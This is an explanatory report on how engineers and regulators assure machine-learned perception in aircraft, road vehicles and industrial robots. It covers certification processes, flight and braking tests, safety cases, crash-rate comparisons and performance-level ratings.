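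Software also fails differently from hardware. Pumps wear out, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from many similar pumps. A faulty program normally gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs.

For these reasons, authorities assess how software was developed instead of asking for a tested failure rate. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sets objectives such as tracing each requirement to the code and testing it. It has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Authorities accept this process as sufficient reason to believe that few dangerous errors remain, although even meeting all 71 objectives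 doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

This argument is weaker for a neural network, which will miss some objects even if its developers followed every step correctly. Certification therefore needs both evidence about the development process and a measured error rate, and the safety assessment has to show that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate errors at that rate.

### The W-shaped process

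Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, from the whole aircraft to single parts of the software, and tests go back up the right side. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for machine learning in a joint project that ended in 2020, which gives the drawing the shape of a W. The middle peak is a check of the trained model before developers convert it for the aircraft. The steps are:

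1. **Requirements:** Engineers state what the network must do and in which conditions.
2. **Data management:** They collect, label and check separate training, validation and test sets for those conditions.
3. **Learning process management:** They choose the performance measures, target values, candidate networks and training software before training starts.
4. **Model training:** They train and compare models on the validation set, and record the purpose of each experiment.
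5. **Learning process verification:** They run the chosen model on the test set and study its worst errors.
6. **Model implementation:** They convert the model for the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification on the target:** They repeat the measurements on that computer, check timing and memory use, and test the model together with the tracker and other software.
8. **Independent data and learning verification:** They check that nobody used the test set during development and that the data match the stated conditions.
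9. **Requirements verification:** They test the complete item against the requirements from step 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the process with DO-178C. Record-keeping and quality assurance carry over unchanged. For the network, developers would need to show which operating conditions the test data cover, as well as which code the tests have run.

The process controls how developers obtain a result but sets no standard for how good the result must be. Two companies could complete every step and have very different error rates, so the target values in step 3 have to come from the hazard analysis. The study's published sample requirements include no permitted error rate. For example, they require the network to identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away (about 560 metres to 3.7 km) and take less than 5 milliseconds per run. The study lists the quantities that need targets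 at system level, such as false detections per flight hour, but gives no values.

### The runway study of 2021

Balduzzi and colleagues studied an early prototype. Daedalean built it and wrote the report under a contract with the FAA, the US aviation authority. The report is therefore a developer's account of its own product, though FAA staff observed the test flights.

A camera under the wing of a Cessna 182 took six images per second. One network found the runway in the image, and a tracker followed it. A second network received a small image of the runway and estimated six numbers that describe its shape, such as the angle between its sides. Conventional software calculated the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which came from a database, and a Kalman filter smoothed the result. The system was intended for daylight, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the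 horizon and visibility of at least 4 km.

Developers trained and checked the second network with about 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports and 30,000 synthetic images. Each photograph took a person about 20 seconds to label, or roughly 1,100 hours in total. One approach lasts about 90 seconds and produces 540 images. The 200,000 photographs therefore correspond to only about 370 approaches, so the effective sample size is far smaller than the number of images.

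The study's handling of labels is an example of process evidence. One team labelled the images, and the development team inspected a random sample from each batch. The inspectors could accept or reject a whole batch but not correct individual labels, because fixing only the errors they saw would have left the others. The software also stored a digital fingerprint of each file and of the files it came from, so an auditor could trace a trained model back to the original flights.

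To measure coverage, the researchers divided each of three position parameters into ten ranges, giving 1,000 combinations. About 700 contained at least one image. Most of the others were positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. Developers can fill these gaps with synthetic images, but then the evidence for the most dangerous positions depends on computer graphics. The data, which the researchers considered incomplete, also lacked desert landscapes and runways wider than 50 metres, and contained too little bad weather.

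### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar runways

One of the six numbers is the height in the image of the vanishing point, where the lines along the runway's sides would meet. An error in this number affects the calculated position. The network also estimates its own uncertainty as a standard deviation. If this estimate is right and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of errors should be smaller than one standard deviation. The table shows an intermediate stage of training:

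| Validation images | Median error | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 pixels | 16.8 pixels | 73% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

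The median error was about ten times as large on new runways as on random images from the training flights. Some of those random images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so the low error in the first row is weak evidence of accuracy in new places.

The network was also badly overconfident on the new runways, which is a problem because the filter gives more weight to measurements with low reported uncertainty. The system's monitor for unusual images relies partly on the same uncertainty, so it may not flag runways where the network is confident but wrong.

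Daedalean did not prepare a test set because the system was still being designed and a suitable set would have cost too much. The researchers tested on the validation images instead. They had already used these images to choose between models, so the study demonstrates step 5 of the W-shaped process but does not complete it.

They also looked at the images with the largest errors. Some runways were too far away to see clearly, and others were so close that the aircraft was outside the system's limits. In one case, the network was right and the label was wrong. In another check, they blurred small parts of the image and found that the result depended mainly on the runway's edges and corners and on the horizon. This makes it less likely that the network had learned to recognise particular buildings, but it doesn't show how accurate the network is at a new airport.

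### How long errors last

A filter reduces random errors by combining several images. Averaging the 12 images in two seconds of video would reduce the typical error by a factor of 3.5, the square root of 12, if their errors were independent. If the errors changed so slowly that the 12 images were equivalent to only two independent ones, the factor would be 1.4. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measured how long errors persisted from image to image, and compared a Kalman filter with a moving average.

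No filter can remove an error that stays constant throughout an approach. One test flight had such an error because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. A narrow runway nearby can look the same in a camera image as a wider one farther away, so calculating the distance requires the width. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, every distance and altitude comes out 6% too small. The angle of descent stays correct because both values shrink by the same proportion.

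The pilot couldn't have seen this error on the display either. The display draws the outline of the detected runway over the camera image, and the outline still fits perfectly when the width in the database is wrong. The study argues that if the outline fits, the calculated position must be right, but this holds only if the database is correct.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, the Cessna made two flights with 18 test approaches:

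| Runway | Approaches | Training approaches on this runway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 4 | 25 | Guidance on all four, with short interruptions on two during deliberate sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 4 | None | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 3 | None | Guidance on all three, despite strong glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 7 | 2 | Guidance on all seven, starting later as it got darker |

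On the two approaches without guidance, a parallel runway came into view first and the system did not track the right one. It detected that its estimates were very uncertain and withheld them, which is a much safer failure than guiding the pilot to the wrong runway. Each flight also ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida. On the second flight's landing there, the system did not find the runway in the dusk, although the FAA pilots could see it. The light was well below the system's stated limit.

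Two of the 18 approaches had no guidance. If we treat the approaches as independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 31%. None of the 18 produced dangerous guidance, but the upper bound on that rate is still about 15%. These figures are too favourable, because all the approaches took place on one day, with one aircraft and on four runways. Together they lasted about 27 minutes, whereas demonstrating that a large aircraft meets the limit for major failures would take 300,000 hours.

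The flights also had no precise reference for the aircraft's position. The researchers used GPS, with an assumed error of 10 metres, and found that the camera's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS-based value for most of the first approach. They measured the angle of descent from a point 1,000 metres beyond the start of the runway. When the aircraft is 560 metres before the runway, an altitude error of 10 metres changes this angle by 0.37 degrees. GPS was therefore too imprecise to confirm accuracy of 0.3 degrees near the end of the approach, where accuracy matters most.

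The equipment also differed from the planned product. The monitor for unusual images was switched off because it was unfinished. The onboard computer was so slow that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the system estimated the runway's position from the rotation of the image. This caused the interruptions during sharp turns.

The flights were more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. They revealed the confusion between parallel runways, the wrong database entry and the interruptions. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The researchers then drew fault trees to trace the possible causes of two kinds of failure they had seen, in which the system, without warning, either stopped giving guidance or gave wrong guidance.

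### Combining evidence for detectors and trackers

The runway study concentrated on the second network because Cima and colleagues had already analysed a similar detector and tracker in a system that detects other aircraft. Their study, from a project that ended in May 2021, covers how to classify the errors of the combined system and how to divide assurance levels between the network and the other components.

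The tracker and the network need different evidence. Developers can write and test the tracker under DO-178C, while the network goes through the W-shaped process. Because the pilot sees only confirmed tracks, the requirements have to describe the tracks, for example with a limit on false tracks per flight hour or on the chance that an aircraft in view stays undetected for more than a set number of seconds.

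As with misses, multiplying the error rates of single images doesn't give these figures. Suppose a detector processes six images per second and produces a false detection in 1% of them, and the tracker confirms a track after three detections in a row. If the false detections were independent, a false track would appear about once in 46 hours. But the detector would repeat its error in successive images of the river with two bridges, so the tracker would confirm a false track there almost at once. Engineers therefore have to measure false tracks on complete flight recordings that include such places.

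Some failures occur only when the two parts work together. In the sharp turns over Florida, the detector ran too rarely for the tracker to keep up with the movement. Neither testing the network on stored images nor reviewing the tracker's code would have revealed this. Step 7 of the W-shaped process therefore includes tests of the network and the surrounding software on the final computer.

### The rules in 2026

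In their 2021 report, Balduzzi and colleagues expected an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft by the end of 2022. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, is writing it under the name ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The draft covers supervised learning up to level C, for models that do not change once in service. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month. EUROCAE's committee page gives a new target of 31 December 2026.

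EASA has two documents in progress. NPA 2025-07, a proposal from November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on it. The second document is a concept paper that explains what EASA may expect from applicants. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation, where the person responsible may be at a remote location or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

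In the United States, the FAA has funded research into another route, although the resulting reports do not represent its policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews existing test methods and describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards. Under this approach, developers have to argue that a product has three properties:

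- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

This gives developers more freedom than a fixed list of objectives, because they can choose evidence that suits a neural network. It also makes approval depend more on the reviewers' judgement. An argument for intent for the test vehicle in Tempe would have had to cover jaywalking pedestrians, though reviewers could have overlooked them too.

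Paul and colleagues tried the approach on a hypothetical level A system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Their earlier example was a level D system, whose failure would have had only minor effects. In the new study they tested whether engineers can build such an argument for a function whose failure is more dangerous, but no authority has had to accept or reject the argument. Three cameras protect against faults such as a dirty lens, but networks trained on similar images could still make the same mistake at the same time.

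### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

PilotEye could provide the first practical test of these ideas. It uses a camera and Daedalean's neural network to show pilots other aircraft and drones, and runs on a computer from the US manufacturer Avidyne. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied for certification in December 2021. The FAA was to certify the system at level C while EASA reviewed it. PilotEye was expected to become the first certified cockpit application with a machine-learned component in civil aviation, according to the article, which reads like the supplier's own description.

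Avidyne's founder, Dan Schwinn, later told Aerospace Testing International that the company was still aiming for approval that year, but that the system's novelty put the date at risk. By June 2025, the certification work on PilotEye and Daedalean's related product Ailumina Vista had passed two of four audits, and approval was expected by the end of 2025. No announcement of approval seems to have followed.

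The FAA's four software audits normally cover planning, development, verification and final results, in that order. If they did here, the remaining two were the ones that examine the test evidence. Passing the first two would show that the authorities had accepted the plans and the way the developers worked, but not that the detector was good enough.

### Should machine learning stop at level C?

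The draft standard excludes machine learning from functions that need level A or B. One reason is that the extra objectives at those levels mostly require closer examination of the code, which reveals little about a network's behaviour. Measured error rates can't provide the missing evidence, because no test set is large enough to show that failures are as rare as those levels require. The exclusion also lets authorities gain experience with systems whose errors a pilot can still correct.

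One objection is that the limit treats all networks alike. Proofs can cover large ranges of encounters for small collision-avoidance networks, but only tiny changes to single images for camera-based detectors. A higher level would be reasonable for a network that developers can verify almost completely, though they would still have to show that its inputs are correct.

Level C may be too lenient for some uses. The runway study rates wrong guidance as major on the assumption that the pilot will notice the error by looking outside. A pilot who has seen the system work on hundreds of approaches may check less carefully. The assumption is even weaker for a traffic detector, because pilots use it to find aircraft they might not see themselves. The severity rating should therefore be based on tests of how well pilots notice the system's errors, as well as on engineers' opinions.

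The limit also affects the tasks for which aviation most needs machine learning. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. The pilot is also least able to check the result then, so an error is likely to be more severe and the system is likely to need a higher assurance level.

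Developers can partly avoid the limit through the design of the aircraft. Established guidelines allow a level C component in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided that an independent level A component would also have to fail for the function to fail. The level A component could be conventional software that compares the camera's guidance with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, and aborts the landing if they disagree. This works for a runway because its position is known in advance. Checking the detection of a small aircraft that transmits no position is much harder, because the aircraft carrying the camera may have no conventional sensor that can detect it.

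## Road vehicles: safety cases, tests and field records

An aircraft system needs a lower assurance level if the pilot can correct a camera's error by looking out of the window. A driver can provide the same check on the road. In driver assistance, a human watches the traffic and remains responsible even if the car steers and brakes, whereas in automated driving nobody supervises the system.

Suppose attentive drivers fail to brake for a pedestrian in one of 100,000 encounters. If the driver and the detector fail independently, adding emergency braking that misses 10% of pedestrians would reduce this to one crash in a million encounters. A driverless car with the same detector and no other sensor would hit one pedestrian in ten. To match the car with a driver, the driverless car's complete system could fail only once in a million encounters. At night, the car with a driver will do worse than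 this calculation suggests, because a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both the driver and the camera to see.

False braking limits driver assistance more tightly than it limits driverless cars. If 10 million cars each drive 20,000 km a year and brake falsely once per million kilometres, they brake falsely 200,000 times a year, mostly on trips where the driver needed no help. Developers of emergency braking therefore have a reason to choose a high confidence threshold and accept more missed detections. A driverless car needs a lower threshold and has to handle the resulting false alarms by using a second sensor or slowing down gently.

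Some automated cars can alert a human to take over. This doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses, because an undetected pedestrian can't trigger the alert.

### How four standards divide the work

Four documents cover different reasons why a car might hit a pedestrian at night:

| Document | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A loose cable freezes the camera image |
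| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance or specification without a malfunction | The camera works, but the detector misses a pedestrian in black |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training data contain too few pedestrians on unlit streets |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles without human supervision | The company can't show that its evidence covers rainy nights |

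Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether people can prevent the harm. An attentive driver can lower the rating, so a function may need stricter development in a driverless car. ISO 21448 requires engineers to find the conditions, such as low sun, that trigger a dangerous weakness, and to search for conditions they don't yet know about.

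ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI to these two standards, including on data, training and monitoring after release. UL 4600 covers the safety argument for the whole vehicle and can draw on evidence from the other three. It lists topics that a safety case has to address but sets no maximum miss rate, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different risks.

### A safety case for pedestrians at night

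Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. One small branch might concern a driverless car that travels at up to 10 m/s on wet, unlit streets, where it needs 21.7 metres to stop. The main claim is that the car detects a pedestrian in its path too late to stop in at most one of 1,000 encounters. Three further claims support it, here with invented results:

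| Supporting claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A track confirmed 22 metres away leaves enough room to stop | Brake tests with a fully loaded car on wet asphalt | Wet leaves and worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance |
| The camera system confirms the track by then in at least 99% of encounters | One late track in 475 independent night encounters, measured on the car's own computer | Few of the pedestrians wore reflective clothing |
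| The lidar detects at least 90% of the pedestrians whom the camera system misses | No lidar misses among 30 such pedestrians | Most of these 30 encounters took place on dry nights, and rain weakens both sensors |

If both sensor claims hold, both sensors fail together in at most 1% × 10% = 0.1% of encounters. By the rule of three and its extension to one failure, the results support each claim with 95% confidence, so confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

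Evidence for the lidar is the hardest to collect. If the camera system misses one pedestrian in 475, engineers need about 14,000 encounters to find 30 misses. They could stage encounters in which the camera is likely to fail, but those failures might not resemble the ones in traffic.

The doubts should affect how the company uses the car. It could keep the car off unlit streets in the rain until it has tested the lidar in those conditions. After release, it could count late tracks and withdraw the second claim if they exceed 1%. The company chooses which evidence to include, so outside reviewers need access to the failed tests as well as successful ones.

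The UN's new rules for automated driving make a safety case a legal requirement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them in June 2026. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, record safety-relevant data and monitor their vehicles in service. The January draft requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

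The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements. Countries in the older one accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer one, which doesn't provide for this, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UN official gave January 2027. The later date fits the older agreement better, because countries normally have six months to object after the formal notice, which the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July. The rules don't cover assisted driving systems, which steer and brake under a driver's supervision and fall under the separate UN Regulation No. 171, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

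Companies also sell tools for building a safety case. Nvidia's Halos SAFE links simulation, hardware and software tests, road tests and monitoring, and covers systems from driver assistance to robotaxis. It defines scenarios with measurable conditions and pass criteria, so that engineers can repeat a test and trace its evidence. Motor1 notes that Halos SAFE is not a certification and doesn't guarantee that a vehicle is safe. Even a well-organised safety case can include too few night encounters, for example. Nvidia also supplies driving technology to carmakers, so it has a commercial interest in how they assess it.

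### Prescribed braking tests

Driver assistance is easier to test on a track, because the result can be as simple as whether the car hits a dummy. The US insurance institute IIHS first rated automatic pedestrian braking at night on 2022 models. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that four earned the highest rating, while the lowest-rated cars barely slowed, or didn't slow at all, in several tests with both low and high beams.

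Field records show why night tests matter. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether street lighting and clothing affect automatic braking for pedestrians at night. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that crossed the road from either side. It wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on its joints and limbs, or white. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux. The two crossing directions, four outfits and three light levels gave 24 combinations, all tested with low beams. Two more tests used high beams with the mannequin in black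 on an unlit road. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials of each test and stopped early if the result was clear.

| Car | Trials with a collision | Speed reduction, black clothing, unlit road: low beams / high beams | Response to reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% | 0% / 40% | Did not slow down |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | 30% / 68% | Did not slow down |
| Subaru Forester | 2% | 100% / 100% | Stopped in all but one trial |

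In its one failure, the Forester still slowed by more than 80%, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*.

Safety + Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing IIHS says* reports that Kidd thinks the moving strips, which help drivers recognise a person, probably confounded the sensors. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured braking rather than detection. The detector may have missed the mannequin, or later software may have rejected it as a false alarm. The percentages aren't crash rates for traffic, because the researchers gave every combination about the same weight.

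Even so, the experiment shows that a pass under one set of conditions may be a poor guide to performance under another. AutoInformed's *High visibility clothing thwarts crash avoidance systems* reports that the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in IIHS's regular night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CX-5 had no such rating.

The United States adopted its own braking rule, FMVSS No. 127, in 2024 for nearly all new cars and light trucks. These vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. At 45 mph (20 m/s), a car that starts to brake after half a second and slows at 6 m/s² needs about 44 metres to stop. At that distance,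 an adult is about 78 pixels tall in the earlier camera example.

The automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers is still September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the road-safety agency NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is final. The agency said that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking.

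Carmakers sued over the rule in 2025. Their association says that without major changes, the rule will make cars brake unpredictably (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary and dangerous (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

Both sides have some evidence. The Forester on sale in 2023 could stop for pedestrians in the dark at 40 km/h, though the rule also requires braking at much higher speeds. False braking is also a problem, at least for trucks. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and truck drivers have blamed similar events on shadows from overpasses and guardrails on curves (Land Line's *NHTSA*). FMVSS No. 127 tests for false braking by having a car drive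 over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow.

### Perception faults and planning faults

When a vehicle fails in traffic, investigators need to find out which part of the software was responsible. In the Tempe crash, the tracker discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever the software reclassified her.

This loss matters because measured positions are imprecise. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm in a tenth of a second. If each measured position can be wrong by 20 cm, two positions a tenth of a second apart aren't enough to tell whether the person is moving. After a full second, the person has moved 1.4 metres, far more than the error. A tracker that restarts every few tenths of a second never collects enough positions to predict the crossing. In Tempe, the software also treated objects in the class "other"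 as stationary.

Better classification would only have hidden this tracking fault. Engineers can test for such a fault by feeding the tracker correct positions while changing the class at random. The predicted path should barely change. The one-second delay before braking was a separate planning fault that would have remained even with a perfect tracker.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, and it relies on cameras. If glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, the detector can't find them, but a runtime monitor might still detect that the image is poor, so that the system can warn the driver or slow down. Investigators therefore have to examine the monitor and the planner as well as the detector,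 and find out whether the driver had enough time to react.

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes that autumn, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent such passes. Waymo announced a software recall in December 2025.

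The car in Atlanta had probably detected the bus, since it stopped at first. It may have failed to detect the lights and stop arm, which would be a perception fault, or it may have recognised them and applied the rule wrongly, which would be a planning fault. A video from outside the car can't show which fault occurred, but engineers can replay the encounter and give the planner the correct state of the lights. If the car still drives on, a better detector won't solve the problem.

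### What robotaxi crash records can show

Waymo's researchers compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's cars drove those miles without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes in the same areas and adjusted it for unreported crashes and for the places where Waymo drives most.

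Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). Their rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or death was 85% lower, but the interval ran from 39% to 99%, so the rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 1% of the human rate.

A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to compare death rates. At the US rate in the RAND study, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 54% chance of covering it without a death. The human benchmark adds uncertainty because the result depends on how many unreported crashes the researchers assume. It would also help if researchers outside the company repeated the analysis.

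The results are good evidence about Waymo's service in these cities, but not about its camera-based detector. The cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and staff can advise them remotely. If the camera misses a pedestrian whom the lidar detects, no crash occurs and the record doesn't show the miss. A cautious planner can also make up for late detections. Another company therefore couldn't use Waymo's record to justify a camera-only car, even if it bought the same detector. Waymo would also need new evidence after a major software change.

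Crash records can also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as a car illegally passing a school bus.

### How much safer than a human driver?

Families for Safe Streets, a US organisation that supports crash victims, wants automated vehicles to meet a higher standard than the UN's benchmark of a careful human driver. It would require them to be at least ten times as safe as people, averaged over all the domains in which they operate, and no more dangerous than a human driver in any single domain. The group's policy counsel, Marco Conner, sets out the proposal in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. He cites Waymo's claim to be roughly eight to 12 times safer, but says the data are limited and need independent verification.

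The second condition matters because a car can be safe on average but dangerous in one domain. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on most roads and 6 on unlit ones, while an automated car has 0.05 and 7.2. If both drive 2% of their miles on unlit roads, the automated car's overall crash rate is almost 11 times lower than the human rate, but its rate on unlit roads is 20% higher.

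This condition is also hard to verify. Showing that the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death, and each domain would need its own test of roughly that size. Companies could reduce the testing by defining a few broad domains, but a broad domain could again hide poor performance on unlit roads. Regulators would have to define the domains themselves and rely on less severe crashes for most of the evidence.

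The argument for a lower safety standard is that waiting also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. For example, if cars that halve the death rate did a tenth of US driving, they would prevent about 2,000 of the roughly 40,000 road deaths each year. Delaying them by five years would lead to about 10,000 more deaths.

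This calculation assumes that the cars halve the death rate, which companies can't show until they have driven hundreds of millions of miles. It also leaves out who bears the risk. If the cars prevent many deaths among their passengers but hit more pedestrians at night, total deaths could fall while people who never chose to use the cars become less safe. A regulator could accept cars that are less than ten times safer on average and still keep the second condition. It could then start with small fleets and exclude unlit roads until the evidence covers them.

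## Robots and industrial machines

Unlike a car, which has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, a factory robot can usually stop for anything that comes near it. Engineers therefore often rely on a simple certified sensor to protect workers, and use a learned vision model for ordinary work such as finding parts, planning a route or slowing down early for people.

### Two separate channels

On a typical warehouse robot, a laser scanner near the floor measures distances in a horizontal plane. If anything enters a protective zone around the robot, a safety controller stops the wheels, regardless of the vision model's output.

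Suppose the robot meets ten people an hour in its path and the vision model misses one in 1,000. About every 100 hours, the model would miss someone and the scanner would make the robot stop abruptly instead of driving at that person. Engineers can show that the model misses at most one person in 1,000 by testing it for 3,000 encounters without a miss, which takes 300 hours. If the model were the only protection and were allowed only one dangerous failure in a million hours, the same kind of test would take 3 million hours.

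This only works if a fault in the ordinary software can't block the stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell at Siemens with a certified light curtain, a row of light beams across the open side. The robot's lidar can also stop the robot, but the researchers left this function out of their safety argument because nobody had established its reliability or independence.

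Engineers can test for such faults by corrupting the messages between a robot's software modules. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of this kind on 17 robotic systems over five years, using a tool called ASTAA. The tool intercepts messages, replaces single values with extreme or invalid ones, and checks whether the robot still obeys safety rules, such as never moving while its emergency stop is on. The tests found hundreds of bugs, including one that could make a robot's arm hit its own base and another that let a ground vehicle exceed its speed limit.

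A few bad values were often enough to cause a failure. Suppose a fault replaces a distance with "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results. A less-than comparison with this value is always false, so a rule that stops the robot below 2 metres would never apply. ASTAA's results are little evidence of how well a detector finds people, because ASTAA did not alter camera images. PROBE has since done so for the laptop-repair robot. Philip Koopman, one of ASTAA's developers, later led the drafting of UL 4600, the safety-case standard for driverless vehicles.

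### What the simple sensor misses

A scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects the shins of a standing worker. It can miss an arm resting on the floor, or a person leaning into the robot's path from behind a workbench. A camera might see both, but in those cases the vision model is again the only protection.

The scanner also can't distinguish a person from a box, so the robot stops for every misplaced pallet. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system meant to avoid such stops for a fixed robot arm. It should stop the arm for a person but let it continue when a driverless transport vehicle passes. If the model mistakes a person for a vehicle, the arm keeps moving, so the system needs much stronger evidence than one that only saves time.

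It seems possible to derive definite performance requirements for the model, although Kurzidem and colleagues disagree and recommend improving it step by step. For example, if ten people an hour approach the arm and it is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours, the model can miss at most one person in 10 million, assuming that every miss is dangerous. Demonstrating that the model meets this requirement is harder than deriving it.

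### Performance levels and hardware faults

Machine builders rate safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, or by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level has a range for the rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that stop the safety function from working:

| Dangerous failures per million hours | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | a | None |
| 3 to 10 | b | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | c | 1 |
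| 0.1 to 1 | d | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | e | 3 |

The rate alone isn't enough for a level. Assessors also look at redundancy, self-tests and the development process.

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair lists a rate of 2,951 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, or about one in 38 years. The sensor's self-tests detect 2,801 of these, so that the machine can stop. The 150 that go undetected, or 0.15 per million hours, are the rate that puts the sensor in PL d and SIL 2. Engineers then have to add the rates for the controller and the brakes, because a failure in any of the three can keep the machine from stopping.

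These rates don't include a detector's misses. If the model in the warehouse example ran on a computer with the same 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours, it would still miss 10,000 people in a million hours. A high PL for the computer would therefore not be evidence that the model detects people reliably.

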